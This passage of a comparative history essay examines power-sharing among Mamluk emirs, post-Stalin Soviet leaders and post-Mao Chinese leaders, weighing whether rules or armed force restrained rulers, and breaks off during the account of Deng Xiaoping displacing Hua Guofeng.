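Al-Nasir Muhammad, a son of Qalawun, was twice sultan in name only before he ruled. The emirs enthroned him in 1293, at the age of eight, after his brother Khalil's murder. They deposed him a year later and restored him in 1299. For the next ten years two emirs, Salar and Baybars al-Jashnakir, governed in his name. In 1309 he left Cairo, saying he was going on pilgrimage, and shut himself up in the castle of Karak, east of the Dead Sea. Baybars took the throne, but governors in Syria rallied to al-Nasir Muhammad, and in 1310 he returned to Cairo and began his third reign. When his men brought Baybars to him, he complained that Baybars used to refuse him roast goose. He had Baybars strangled almost to death, revived him to curse him, and had him strangled again.

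He then removed the emirs who might have done the same to him. Salar died in prison in 1310. Qarasunqur, whose mamluks had captured Baybars, soon fled to the Mongols. The sultan gave the vacant ranks to his own mamluks. He went on removing men who grew too strong. In 1340 he ordered the execution of Tankiz, who had governed Damascus for him for almost thirty years.

In 1315 al-Nasir Muhammad ordered another land survey. It raised the sultan's share of Egypt's revenue from four parts in 24 to ten and left fourteen for the emirs and the halqa together. This was a smaller cut than Lajin's, so the two cases are not exactly alike. But Lajin had reduced the emirs' income while they could still kill him. Al-Nasir Muhammad broke up the leading households before he made the largest increase in his own share, which lowered the emirs' chances of a successful rebellion. He reigned for another 26 years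 and died a natural death in 1341.

The senior emirs kept their council under al-Nasir Muhammad. Levanoni notes that al-Umari, a writer of the time, described it as a consulting body of old and powerful emirs of a hundred. As Svolik's theory predicts, the council did not stop the sultan from arresting whomever he liked. If a norm of equal sharing had restrained the early sultans, it did not restrain him for long once he could safely ignore it.

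Levanoni sees this reign as the turning point of Mamluk history. She argues that the sultan discarded the old rules of training and promotion, recruited sons of mamluks and men who had never been mamluks, and spent so much that he badly weakened the state's ability to withstand the crises of the later fourteenth century. She acknowledges that many of the chroniclers she relies on idealised the first sultans, but she found that their accounts of the early period agreed with those of writers who had lived through it. Her argument that the system changed is more secure than the chroniclers' complaints that soldiers had become worse men.

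The sultan's mamluks owed their loyalty to him because he had bought them, and that loyalty did not pass to his sons. His death therefore split the force he had collected among the emirs who commanded it. His son Abu Bakr succeeded smoothly in June 1341, but the emirs had deposed him by August.

*Caught between heredity and merit* (Van Steenbergen, 2015) follows Qawsun, an emir who tried to concentrate power again. He had about 700 mamluks, seven times what the highest rank required, and he received most of the revenues redistributed after his rival Bashtak fell. He put Kujuk, a child of between five and eight, on the throne, and for some months his own accession seemed inevitable. But emirs in Syria took up the cause of Kujuk's elder brother Ahmad, and in January 1342 Qawsun's colleagues in Cairo arrested him. He was strangled in prison. Although his household was strong, the other emirs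 were able to defeat him together before he could take the throne.

Aydughmish, one of the men who arrested Qawsun, had run the royal stables for thirty years. The emirs had offered him the viceroy's office before they offered it to Qawsun, and he had refused it. A few months after Qawsun's fall, he gave up a strong position in Cairo to become a governor in Syria. Van Steenbergen suggests that he did not share the others' ambition. He may also have been deterred by what happened to ambitious emirs such as Qawsun.

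### Why the emirs kept choosing Qalawun's family

Over the next forty years the emirs put twelve descendants of al-Nasir Muhammad on the throne, one of them twice. Van Steenbergen (2006), in *Order Out of Chaos*, counts 74 political conflicts between 1341 and 1382, and stresses that individuals and their personal ties mattered more than institutions. Irwin concedes that nobody questioned the family's right to the throne, though he finds no explicit theory of hereditary succession. Levanoni regards the dynasty as a façade that let unstable coalitions of emirs rule behind short-lived sultans.

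The emirs seem to have wanted more than figureheads, since they usually enthroned adults rather than small children. Van Steenbergen (2007), in *Is anyone my guardian . . . ?*, collects the chroniclers' evidence on the sultans' ages and finds that only five of the thirteen enthronements clearly involved minors. The other sultans were adults by the standards of the time, aged from about fourteen to 24, and most of them fought the emirs for control. For more than ten years after Qawsun's fall, the emirs enthroned the brothers in order of age.

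| Sultan | Born | Enthroned |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad | 1318 | 1342 |
| Isma'il | 1325 | 1342 |
| Sha'ban | 1327 | 1345 |
| Hajji | 1332 | 1346 |
| Hasan | about 1336 | 1347 |
| Salih | about 1337 | 1351 |

If the emirs had picked these six names in random order, the chance of this exact order would have been one in 720. When they deposed Salih in 1354, they brought back his elder brother Hasan. The birth dates of three other brothers are unknown, so the rule may have had exceptions. Van Steenbergen calls the pattern a dynastic reflex. He thinks the long, successful reigns of Qalawun and al-Nasir Muhammad had given the family a historic right that emirs could not easily deny.

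Dominant emirs wanted a child as sultan. Qawsun chose Kujuk when he was trying to rule alone, and Yalbugha replaced a grown sultan with the ten-year-old Sha'ban. When no emir was dominant, the group usually chose the eldest candidate, even though an adult was harder to control. One possible reason is that rivals who would never have agreed on the candidates' merits could agree on which brother was older, and none of them had to accept another emir as his master. Van Steenbergen says the reasons for the preference remain a matter for speculation.

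In 1361 the emirs considered only members of al-Nasir Muhammad's family for sultan, but they rejected the candidates they feared. They passed over Husayn, his last surviving son, because they thought he would take power without them. They also rejected a son of Hasan, the sultan Yalbugha had just overthrown, because he would have a duty to avenge his father. They settled on a third member of the family.

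These years also produced the nearest thing to collegial rule. When the emirs enthroned the eleven-year-old Hasan in 1347, a council of six emirs governed in his name. It lasted three years. In December 1350 Hasan called the judges and emirs together and asked whether anyone was still his guardian. They all answered that he was their master, and he immediately had a council member arrested. The emirs deposed him the following August. He recovered the throne in 1354 and held it until Yalbugha overthrew him in 1361. The council broke down because its members needed a sultan in whose name they could govern, and Hasan grew old enough to claim power himself.

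### The caliph and the oath

The emirs were foreigners and former slaves. Levanoni argues that they could gain legitimacy with the people only as defenders of Islam. The Mongols had destroyed the Abbasid caliphate in Baghdad in 1258, and Baybars restored it in Cairo under a member of the same family. The caliph, in principle the head of the Muslim community, had no troops but formally invested each sultan with authority.

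The caliph usually confirmed whoever had won. When Baybars al-Jashnakir was losing his throne to al-Nasir Muhammad, the caliph supported him by declaring that kingship does not pass by inheritance, but Baybars still lost. In 1377, however, the emir Aynabak asked a later caliph to depose the boy sultan Ali, a great-grandson of al-Nasir Muhammad, in favour of Ahmad, an emir's son. The caliph refused to depose "a king, son of a king" for such a candidate. Aynabak replied that Ahmad was really Sultan Hasan's child, because his mother was already pregnant by Hasan when she passed to a new husband. The caliph answered that nobody could attest to this. Aynabak replaced the caliph for a few weeks, but Ali kept the throne.

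An emir who thought that force alone made a sultan would not have invented a royal father for his candidate. Yalbugha had done something similar in his last days, when the sultan was with the rebels. He enthroned another prince of the family on the island he still held, and people mocked the boy as the "sultan of the island". Both emirs expected soldiers or other emirs to care about descent, which is evidence against Beaumont's claim that only power conferred legitimacy, at least for the fourteenth century. But descent did far more to keep the throne in the family than to keep any particular sultan on it.

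It is unclear how far the emirs believed in hereditary rule. The historian David Ayalon found no sign that anyone in Mamluk history planned to make the sultanate non-hereditary. Levanoni describes the Mamluks' attitude to succession as ambiguous. Barquq ended the Qalawunid family's rule in 1382 by deposing Hajji, the last boy sultan, after a generation of disorder had made people want an adult. The chronicler al-Ayni wrote that the times needed a mature sultan who could understand what people said to him and answer. When rebels drove Barquq out in 1389, they put Hajji back on the throne, and Barquq had to win it a second time. In the fifteenth century, emirs still let a dead sultan's son succeed him, usually until an emir was ready to take the throne.

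According to Van Steenbergen, every sultan, whatever his claim, needed an oath of allegiance from the leading emirs. The oath gave the emirs a formal occasion to refuse a candidate, but it was weak as a promise. In 1412 Barquq's son Faraj surrendered to two rebel emirs, Nawruz and Shaykh, who together with the caliph had given him a written pledge of safety. The emirs cared enough about the pledge to find judges who would rule that it no longer applied, and then sent men to kill him. Because neither emir could yet take the throne over the other, they made the caliph sultan. About six months later Shaykh, who commanded the troops in Cairo, took the throne from him.

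## What restrained the Soviet leaders after Stalin?

The Soviet state paid the army and the police, and party committees chose their commanders, so no leader owned soldiers as a Mamluk emir did. A minister could lose control of millions of men in an afternoon if his colleagues dismissed him. Stalin's successors fought four major power struggles under this arrangement between 1953 and 1964, and historians disagree about whether votes or armed men decided them.

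### The offices in March 1953

The party's top committee, the Politburo, was called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966. In principle it answered to the Central Committee, which elected its members and the party's national secretaries. By 1957 this larger body had about 130 voting members, many of them ministers or regional party secretaries.

On 5 March 1953, while Stalin was dying, his lieutenants met and divided up the posts. Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, notes that they also replaced the twenty-five-member Presidium Stalin had created five months earlier with one of ten members, without the approval of a party congress. Georgy Malenkov became premier, which people considered the most important post because Lenin and Stalin had held it. Lavrentii Beria took the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which now included the political police and commanded its own troops and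 the Kremlin guards. Nikolai Bulganin became minister of defence, and one of his deputies was Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the most famous Soviet general of the Second World War. Nikita Khrushchev had only a post in the party secretariat, but in September he became its head, with the title of first secretary.

These men held power through their offices. Bulganin was a party official with a marshal's rank, and no regiment would have followed him out of personal loyalty. Zhukov had admirers throughout the army, but he could not lawfully move troops against the minister's wishes. Beria came closest to having a private force. He had first taken charge of the political police in 1938 and had placed many of his associates in it. He also controlled its archives, which held evidence of what his colleagues had done during Stalin's purges.

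### The arrest of Beria, June 1953

After Stalin's death Beria behaved like a reformer. He ordered a review of the cases against a group of arrested doctors, forbade torture and proposed letting citizens choose where to live. Torigian finds that Beria differed little from his colleagues on policy, even over East Germany, where older accounts said he proposed a dangerous retreat. His colleagues were afraid of his police, which he had used to collect information about party officials in Lithuania, Ukraine and Belorussia. He had also threatened to have Bulganin dismissed.

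Khrushchev sounded out the Presidium one member at a time about removing Beria. According to his memoirs, Kliment Voroshilov, the head of state, began by praising Beria, so Khrushchev kept quiet about the plan. Lazar Kaganovich asked who else was in favour and agreed once he heard there was a majority, though he later denied asking. Anastas Mikoyan wanted to move Beria to the oil industry, where he might still be useful.

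The plotters could not remove Beria by a vote alone, because his men guarded the building where they would vote, so they turned to the army. The commander of the Moscow military district had come from the political police and supported Beria, so Zhukov suggested an exercise that would take the commander out of the city, and General Kirill Moskalenko took his place. On 26 June Zhukov, Moskalenko and several other officers waited in a room next to the Presidium's meeting. When Malenkov pressed a hidden button, they came in and arrested Beria. Around midnight, thirty armed officers replaced the Kremlin guards outside the building where he was being held, and his captors drove him to a garrison. Two tank divisions stood by in the capital.

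It is not certain that anybody voted. Khrushchev wrote that Malenkov called in the officers before a vote could take place, but he told an adviser that he had proposed a motion himself and that everyone had raised their hands. In his surviving notes for the meeting, Malenkov proposed only to remove Beria as deputy premier and put him in charge of the oil industry. The party's constitution entitled Beria to defend himself before the Central Committee, but the committee met a week later and condemned him in his absence. Moskalenko, who had arrested Beria, was one of the eight members of the special court that sentenced him to death in December.

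Armed force decided the contest with Beria. Molotov, Stalin's former foreign minister, later said that such things happen "when the interests of the party demand informal measures". But the plotters had to persuade the officers to act, and according to Malenkov, the premier, another marshal had refused. Moskalenko defended his part by saying that he had carried out an assignment from the party and its Presidium, which would have been harder to claim if Malenkov had not been in the room. Beria's own troops did nothing. By the time they could have learned of the arrest, he had already lost his ministry, and they would have had to fight the army to free him.

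The survivors made sure that nobody inherited Beria's position. Acemoglu and colleagues' model of shrinking juntas leaves out the danger that someone inherits an eliminated member's position. The survivors cut thousands of posts from the ministry and stopped eavesdropping on the marshals. In 1954 they moved the political police into a separate committee, the KGB, which was supposed to report to the party leadership as a whole. Its first head, Ivan Serov, had worked with Khrushchev in Ukraine, so Khrushchev gained more from the change than the others.

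### The attempt to remove Khrushchev, June 1957

Khrushchev turned his colleagues against him by attacking them one by one. In 1955 he got the Presidium to replace Malenkov as premier with Bulganin, and in 1956 he took the foreign ministry from Molotov. In May 1957 he criticised Molotov in front of a gathering of writers, many of whom were not party members. A month later seven of the Presidium's eleven voting members, including Molotov, Malenkov, Kaganovich and Bulganin, tried to dismiss him as first secretary.

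Khrushchev would have lost if the Presidium's vote had been final. He and his allies argued that only the Central Committee could decide the matter, and they stalled. Zhukov, by now minister of defence, attended the Presidium without a vote, but he told its members that the army would not support removing anyone from the leadership. Military aircraft flew Central Committee members to Moscow. About twenty of them, led by Serov and Marshal Ivan Konev, forced their way into the meeting and demanded a full session. Maksim Saburov, one of Khrushchev's opponents, complained that it was "today military officers, and tomorrow tanks", but the majority gave way and agreed to the session.

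At the full session, Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of authorising the execution of 38,679 people under Stalin, and quoted from the documents. Khrushchev had signed death warrants too, as Kaganovich reminded him. But Khrushchev controlled the police and could choose which documents were released. Serov later heard from a senior official that the evidence against Khrushchev no longer existed. The Central Committee condemned Khrushchev's opponents as an "anti-party group", with only Molotov abstaining.

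Zhukov and Serov made the session possible. Mikoyan, who supported Khrushchev, thought the Central Committee would have approved Khrushchev's dismissal if the Presidium had presented it as settled. Once assembled, the members had their own reasons to back him. Between 1953 and early 1956 he had replaced 45 of the 84 regional and republican party secretaries who reported directly to Moscow, and he had given the regions more say over money and appointments. Torigian doubts that this made him overwhelmingly popular. Many officials disliked his attack on Stalin's memory, and ministers did not want to leave Moscow for the new regional economic councils. Torigian also notes that members shouted down Khrushchev's opponents, so the session was hardly a deliberation. But almost no one was willing to speak up for the losing side, which suggests that the members either agreed with Khrushchev or could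 see that he was winning.

Torigian considers it revolutionary that the Central Committee overruled the Presidium in 1957, because it had never done so before. Yet he argues that Beria's opponents had broken the party's constitution by not letting the Central Committee judge his case. By that standard, Khrushchev's appeal to the Central Committee was more lawful than his opponents' attempt to settle the matter within the eleven-man Presidium. Officials had long treated the Central Committee's authority as a formality. The committee could exercise that authority in 1957 because the minister of defence and the head of the KGB would not let the Presidium ignore it.

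The losers kept their lives. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, Malenkov ran a power station in Kazakhstan, and Kaganovich managed a potash works in the Urals.

### The fall of Zhukov, October 1957

Khrushchev rewarded Zhukov with a full seat in the Presidium, then dismissed him four months later. Zhukov had shown that he could save a first secretary, so he might also be able to remove one. Nikolai Ignatov, a Presidium member, accused Zhukov of having favoured a different party leadership before the June crisis and wanted to give Khrushchev a severe reprimand.

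In October Zhukov left on an official visit to Yugoslavia and Albania. While he was abroad, the Presidium discussed complaints that he was weakening the party's political officers in the army and had set up a school for sabotage troops without telling the Central Committee. He returned on 26 October, and the Presidium dismissed him as defence minister the same day. At a Central Committee session on 28 and 29 October, fellow marshals, including Konev, denounced him, and he lost his seats in the Presidium and the Central Committee. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky replaced him as minister.

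Zhukov commanded the army, but when he lost the vote he went home, and no unit moved to help him. Torigian explains that Zhukov was neither able nor willing to fight once the civilian leaders were united behind Khrushchev. That is probably right, but it means that even the most popular soldier in the country could not get troops to obey him against the party's leaders. Khrushchev does not seem to have taken this for granted, since he prepared the case while Zhukov was abroad. The other marshals may also have had selfish motives for not backing him, since several had quarrelled with Zhukov and a new minister would need their help.

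### The removal of Khrushchev, October 1964

In 1958 Khrushchev also became premier. Men he had promoted were running the party apparatus, the army and the police, and he treated the Presidium with contempt. At a meeting in August 1964 he told an official to stick a memorandum into the nose of Dmitry Polyansky, a deputy premier, who protested that he was a human being.

Khrushchev's control of the army and police did not protect him, because he exercised it through men who could turn against him. The plotters included Leonid Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny, both party secretaries, and Vladimir Semichastny, who had headed the KGB since 1961. Khrushchev had told colleagues that he meant to bring younger men into the Presidium. Mikoyan thought this had provoked the plotters, and Torigian also concludes that they acted to save their careers. When Petro Shelest, the party leader in Ukraine, suggested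 an open discussion instead, Brezhnev replied that whoever spoke first would be the first thrown out. Later, hearing that Khrushchev might have learned of the plot, Brezhnev wept and said, "He will shoot all of us."

For months the plotters quietly sought support among Central Committee members. On 12 October, while Khrushchev was on holiday by the Black Sea, the Presidium called him back to Moscow. Semichastny replaced guards who might have been loyal to Khrushchev, then met him at the airport the next day. The defence minister, Malinovsky, had agreed not to interfere. One Presidium member after another attacked Khrushchev, and only Mikoyan suggested letting him keep one of his posts. Alexei Kosygin, another deputy premier, urged the speakers to be brief in case Central Committee members arrived and carried them all out, as in 1957. On 14 October Khrushchev agreed to resign, and the Central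 Committee approved his departure that evening without debate.

The Presidium, the Central Committee and the KGB all sided against Khrushchev in 1964, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the votes from that of force. The KGB mattered mainly because its chairman, Semichastny, could have warned Khrushchev in time for him to arrest the plotters or travel the country rallying support, but did not. But the KGB could not have made Brezhnev first secretary if the Central Committee had rejected him. The plotters took a serious risk by approaching so many of the committee's members, any of whom could have informed on them. They would not have done so if they had thought that the support of the KGB and the Presidium was enough.

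### Rules against another Khrushchev

Many Western scholars had assumed that collective leadership in the Soviet Union was always temporary, because the party secretary could appoint his supporters to regional posts. They would then enter the Central Committee and vote to keep him, which the historian Robert Daniels called a circular flow of power. The political scientist T. H. Rigby questioned the assumption in *The Soviet Leadership* (1970), asking whether the leaders after 1964 had created a self-stabilising oligarchy.

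In October 1964 the Central Committee decided that one man should no longer be both party leader and premier. Brezhnev became party leader and Kosygin premier, and Podgorny became head of state in 1965. Rigby thought the leaders had also reached an understanding to limit each leader's opportunities to appoint his own followers, to distribute seats so that no leader's supporters controlled several of the top bodies, and to keep enough strong figures at the top to balance one another. Each leader would benefit from this arrangement as long as he could not be sure of becoming sole ruler himself.

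The rule that one man could not be both party leader and premier was clear enough that everyone would notice a breach, and neither Brezhnev nor any later Soviet party leader broke it. The balance of power among the leaders did not last as well. Brezhnev gradually removed several of the men who had helped him into office, and in 1977 he took Podgorny's post as head of state. When Brezhnev's health failed, three men effectively made the main decisions: Yuri Andropov of the KGB, Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister. Torigian writes that nobody else in the Politburo dared to oppose what they had agreed with Brezhnev. The leaders could keep a rule for decades, as Rigby argued, but the rule did not prevent one of them from becoming much stronger than the rest.

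Lower officials became more secure in their posts. Khrushchev's 1961 party rules required the party to replace at least a quarter of the Central Committee at each regular election, but the 1966 congress dropped the requirement. About half of the full members had kept their seats in 1961, compared with roughly four in five at the congresses under Brezhnev. This fits Magaloni's argument that officials who can count on a career have less reason to plot. The low turnover also meant that the leaders grew old together.

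The mild treatment of losers affected the leader as well as his colleagues, because colleagues who expect to lose only their careers if a rebellion fails are easier to recruit against him. In Boix and Svolik's model, an undecided ally joins a rebellion if the challenger offers more than ρ × (b + r), where ρ is the share of allies who must join for it to succeed, b is what a loyal ally receives from the leader, and r is what a failed rebel loses. Suppose ρ is one half and b is 1. If failed rebels lose their lives, valued at 9, the challenger has to offer more than 5. If they lose only their careers, valued at 1, he has to offer more than 1.

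But the custom of sparing losers also reduces the leader's risk. In the earlier example he held 0.4, could grab another 0.2 and lost everything if his colleagues rebelled successfully. If they have a 0.35 chance of success, the grab is worth 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39, which is less than the 0.4 he already holds, so he keeps the bargain. If he would get a pension worth 0.1 to him after being removed, the grab is worth 0.425, so he breaks the bargain. The custom may have encouraged Khrushchev to bully his colleagues and also encouraged them to remove him.

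### Torigian's case against the rules

Torigian thinks scholars have greatly overrated the party's institutions. He compares two models of how leaders win power in communist parties. In the economic model, a leader wins by offering the most attractive policies or rewards to a defined group of voters, and the police and army carry out the result. In the authority model, personal prestige and compromising material matter more, the contenders fight over which body gets to decide, and the armed services can choose whose orders to obey.

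Torigian finds that the Soviet evidence fits the authority model. Malenkov, who ran meetings courteously and won popularity by cutting taxes on the peasants, lost to the domineering Khrushchev. Molotov, the supposed hardliner against the West, had sought a broad settlement over Germany and worked on the treaty with Austria that his opponents later accused him of obstructing. Khrushchev exaggerated policy differences to make Molotov look dangerous. Molotov's long record as a revolutionary gave him great authority, and Khrushchev needed Zhukov's reputation and the death lists to destroy it. In *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao*, an interview with Kuo, Torigian adds that policy differences mattered surprisingly little in all the struggles he studied for his book.

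He argues that rules still mattered in these contests, which he calls a "knife fight with weird rules". Contenders tried not to break rules more than they had to, and losers accepted defeat for the sake of the party. Generals and police chiefs did not overthrow a united civilian leadership.

In Engelsberg Ideas' *Stalin, Mao and turbulent transitions in authoritarian regimes*, the historian Mary Elise Sarotte accepts Torigian's argument that the Soviet Union and China failed to institutionalise politics even within their ruling parties. Two other reviews, both titled *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* after his book, are more critical. Shih (2023) agrees that Torigian has restored the police and army to their proper place but thinks he goes too far in dismissing institutions. Torigian requires an institution to have clear rules and a third party to enforce them. Shih replies that people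 can make rules more credible by following them, because breaking them then has worse consequences. He also notes that the party hierarchy decided who could compete. No county official challenged the leaders, and Zhukov never sought the top post, which Shih attributes to the principle that the party controls the army.

Shih's objection is strong. No oligarchy of the kind studied here had an outside enforcer, so under Torigian's definition the Venetian councils would also be weak institutions, even though they restrained doges for centuries. The more useful test is whether members expected one another to act against anyone who broke a rule. By that test, the Central Committee's power over the first secretary became much stronger after 1957, since the plotters of 1964 took it into account in their plans. The rule against shooting defeated leaders was stronger still. Torigian is more convincing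 about the contests themselves, in which nobody followed a rule that would have made him lose.

Wemheuer (2024), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, doubts that Torigian's account is entirely new and complains that he sometimes takes the participants' statements too literally. Wemheuer's examples come from China, but the warning applies to the Soviet evidence too. Beria wrote his friendly letters to his colleagues from a cell, hoping to save his life. Khrushchev, Serov and Mikoyan all wrote memoirs that tend to make their authors look decisive or innocent. On some points, such as the claim that Khrushchev's papers had disappeared, historians depend on Serov, who had his own crimes to hide. The meeting records are better evidence, but they cannot show what the members privately believed.

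### Fear of a new Stalin

Unlike most ruling groups, the leaders had also lived through the mass killing of their colleagues. Of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934, Stalin had 98 arrested and shot, according to Khrushchev's 1956 speech. At the end of his life Stalin denounced Molotov and Mikoyan, and many historians think he meant to kill them.

This fear helped to unite the Presidium against Beria, because he controlled the organisation that had done the killing. In 1957 both sides appealed to the same fear. Malenkov warned the Central Committee that the party had already had a "tragic experience" of putting too much power in one man's hands. Brezhnev replied that Khrushchev's opponents would bring back Stalin's methods. The Committee's members feared the men who had signed the death lists more than they feared Khrushchev, who was then concentrating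 power himself. Fear of a new Stalin therefore did not reliably turn them against the person who threatened collegial rule.

It did more to limit what winners did to losers. After June 1957 Khrushchev had evidence tying Molotov to mass murder, and the Central Committee had shouted "butchers" at Molotov and his allies. Khrushchev could probably have put Molotov on trial, but he made him an ambassador instead. He may have been reluctant to start the killing again, or he may have realised that a trial would reveal his own signatures and frighten everyone else. According to his son, Khrushchev told Mikoyan by telephone on the evening before he resigned in 1964 that nobody could have suggested retirement to Stalin and survived, and that ending this fear was his own contribution.

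The custom of retiring defeated rivals instead of arresting them outlasted the men who had lived in fear of Stalin. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became party leader in 1985, was a child during the purges, yet he followed it too. By then it may have been a norm or simply a habit, since the leadership had not shot a defeated colleague for about thirty years.

### Trust in the regions

The Politburo also depended on officials far from Moscow. Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk's *Substate Dictatorship* (2020) studies regional party secretaries from Stalin's last years to the 1970s. Moscow expected a secretary to deliver grain and keep order. He could do neither alone, so he built a network of subordinates he could rely on. Some secretaries promoted people with something damaging in their past, who would depend on their protection if it came out.

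In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the regional party secretary in Ryazan, south-east of Moscow, promised to triple the region's meat deliveries in a year. To meet the target, officials had farmers slaughter breeding and dairy cattle and bought meat in other regions. Larionov made hundreds of people take part in the deception, and the leadership in Moscow could not learn the truth until the herds were gone. Khrushchev honoured him before the fraud came to light, and Larionov killed himself in 1960.

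Gorlizki and Khlevniuk argue that trust became more important under Brezhnev, who let regional leaders stay in their posts for many years and respected seniority. Regional party secretaries also had votes in the Central Committee, and they made up a large part of it when it saved Khrushchev in 1957. In 1962 he split most regional party committees into one for industry and one for agriculture, which took away half of the secretaries' domain. They made no attempt to save him when he was removed two years later, and his successors reunited the committees within weeks.

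This evidence does not fully support either side of the argument about force and institutions. The secretaries had no troops with which to threaten Moscow, but the leaders needed their information and their control of local officials. The party gave the secretaries a lawful way to use that position against the first secretary. Moscow could not check everything they reported, so trust mattered, and Brezhnev won much of it by leaving them alone. This also protected corruption and kept inefficient men in office, so it may have helped to hold the leadership together while weakening the state.

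### August 1991

The last contest tested the commanders' obedience. In August 1991 eight officials tried to stop Gorbachev, by then president as well as party leader, from signing a treaty that would have given much of Moscow's power to the Soviet republics. They included the vice-president, the premier, the head of the KGB, and the ministers of defence and the interior. Together they formally commanded every armed service in the country.

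On 18 August 1991 the plotters cut off Gorbachev's telephones at his holiday home in Crimea and sent a delegation to demand that he declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. He refused. The next day they announced that he was ill and that the vice-president had replaced him. Several thousand soldiers entered Moscow with tanks. Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic in June, declared the plotters' orders illegal, and crowds gathered to protect the parliament building where he was working. Commanders of the KGB's special forces refused to storm it. The head of the air force opposed the coup, and senior officers of the defence ministry pressed the minister, Dmitry Yazov, to withdraw the troops. He withdrew them on 21 August, and the plotters were soon arrested.

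The plotters of 1991 held all the offices, but these did not give them control. Those who removed Khrushchev in 1964 could point to a Presidium decision, his resignation and a Central Committee vote. The 1991 plotters had no doctor's certificate for the illness they claimed Gorbachev had, and neither the party's Central Committee nor the Soviet parliament had voted to remove him. They derived their authority from a president they had detained. Officers had to choose between the plotters' orders and those of Yeltsin, who had won an election.

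They may have refused for reasons other than a belief that Yeltsin had the right to command. Soldiers had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991, and officers felt that the politicians had left them to take the blame. The plotters also seemed hesitant, so an officer who cared only about his career had reason to wait and see who would win. In October 1993, during Yeltsin's conflict with the Russian legislature, tanks shelled the same parliament building on his orders. Pavel Grachev, the defence minister who carried out the attack, had avoided storming the building in 1991 as commander of the airborne troops. In 1993 he had a written order from an elected president, which suggests that the source of the order mattered. But the president's opponents had also attacked the television centre the night before, so Grachev was facing armed men as well as a crowd.

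## Did China's leaders share power by rule or by balance of strength?

The Chinese Communist Party took its structure from the Soviet party. A congress elects the Central Committee, which chooses the Politburo and, from within it, a Standing Committee of usually five to nine men who make the main decisions. The army belongs to the party and obeys its Central Military Commission. Mao Zedong dominated all these bodies until he died on 9 September 1976, and the leaders who followed him fought over the succession for five years. Later they shared power under both written rules and customs. Scholars disagree about whether the rules restrained them or only reflected the existing balance of strength.

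### The arrests of October 1976

Mao's chosen successor was Hua Guofeng, a former provincial party leader who had become premier that year. His main opponents were the four radicals later called the Gang of Four: Mao's widow Jiang Qing, Zhang Chunqiao, Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen. They had risen during the Cultural Revolution, the campaign that Mao began in 1966 by urging students and workers to attack his own party's officials. Many officials who had survived the campaign hated the four.

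Hua probably had the Politburo votes to remove the radicals. By Torigian's count, six of the thirteen members then in Beijing, including Hua, knew of the plan and supported it, and a few others leaned his way. The radicals had only their own four votes. But the Central Committee might have reversed the Politburo's decision. When Wu De, one of the six, said he favoured holding a meeting, the vice premier Li Xiannian asked him if he knew how Khrushchev had come to power. Wu knew that in 1957 Khrushchev had lost in the Presidium and then won in the Central Committee. Chen Yun, a veteran of the revolution, went through the list of Chinese Central Committee members and concluded that Hua's side could not rely on them.

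Hua turned instead to Wang Dongxing, a Politburo member who commanded the leaders' guards. On 6 October Wang's men arrested all four radicals. The army took no part in the arrests but stood ready. Marshal Ye Jianying, whom the old generals treated as their leader, had warned the heads of the army, navy and air force to keep their forces steady, and soldiers of the Beijing garrison helped occupy the radio and television stations.

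The radicals held military titles but had little control over the army. Zhang Chunqiao headed the army's General Political Department and was political commissar of the Nanjing region, which included Shanghai, but he reportedly called the department post a rubber stamp. Yao wrote in his diary, "I have no iron in my hand, just a pen." The radicals had built up a workers' militia in Shanghai as a counterweight, and after the arrests some of their allies there wanted to fight. Ma Tianshui, one of the city's leaders, answered that the militia could not resist the army, and Shanghai gave in.

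In his review of Torigian, Shih asks why the radicals did not defend themselves better, since General Ding Sheng, who commanded the Nanjing region, got on well with Zhang and even with Jiang. By the time Ding could have acted, the four radicals were already prisoners, and he would have had to march against a premier whom the old marshals supported, the same problem Beria's troops had faced in 1953.

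Torigian finds that the radicals were not planning the coup that Hua's side accused them of. Zhang had told colleagues in Shanghai to support Hua, and he expected the leaders to govern collectively. When Hua's side showed Ma the evidence, Ma complained that they had seized the four first and looked for evidence afterwards. Both Hua's office and Wang's guards mattered. Ye told Hua that the operation would have been difficult without his go-ahead as premier and first vice chairman of the party. Ye also admitted that the method was exceptional and said the party was using it for the last time.

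### How Deng displaced Hua

Hua now chaired both the party and the Military Commission and was still premier. Within five years he had lost all three posts, and the most powerful man in China was Deng Xiaoping, who never took the party's top title. Mao had twice dismissed Deng, who returned to work only in July 1977. A few weeks later, at a celebration of the army's founding, a giant portrait of Deng appeared on the stage and the whole audience stood and applauded. The leadership declared this a serious political incident, and staff officers mocked the announcement.

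The officers respected Deng's war record. He had been secretary of the committee that directed two field armies in the Huaihai campaign of 1948–49, one of the decisive battles of the civil war. Hua had joined the party later and owed his rise to the Cultural Revolution. Torigian argues that the two men agreed on most policies, and that Deng exaggerated their differences to justify removing Hua.

Deng and Hua clashed over the armed forces. In March 1978 an explosion sank a destroyer in the port of Zhanjiang and killed 134 people. Deng, then chief of the general staff, blamed the navy's political commissar, Su Zhenhua. According to a party document of 1981, Su complained to Hua, who promised to inspect the fleet, and Su then prepared 120 ships and 80 aircraft without asking the general staff. The inspection never took place. Twenty years later Hua denied that Su had come to complain, and said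 that a chairman of the Military Commission was entitled to visit the navy. He was surely right about the entitlement, and the reaction from Deng suggests that Deng did not want Hua to use that power.

Deng fought back through the army. In June 1978 he told a conference of its political officers that it was wrong merely to repeat Mao's words. He was attacking the slogan of Hua's allies, which held that the party must uphold whatever Mao had decided. Wang Dongxing had already warned the party's newspapers not to write about the subject, so Deng's supporters published their next article in the army's newspaper. Some officers later said they would have accepted the old slogan without thinking about it if Deng had not spoken.

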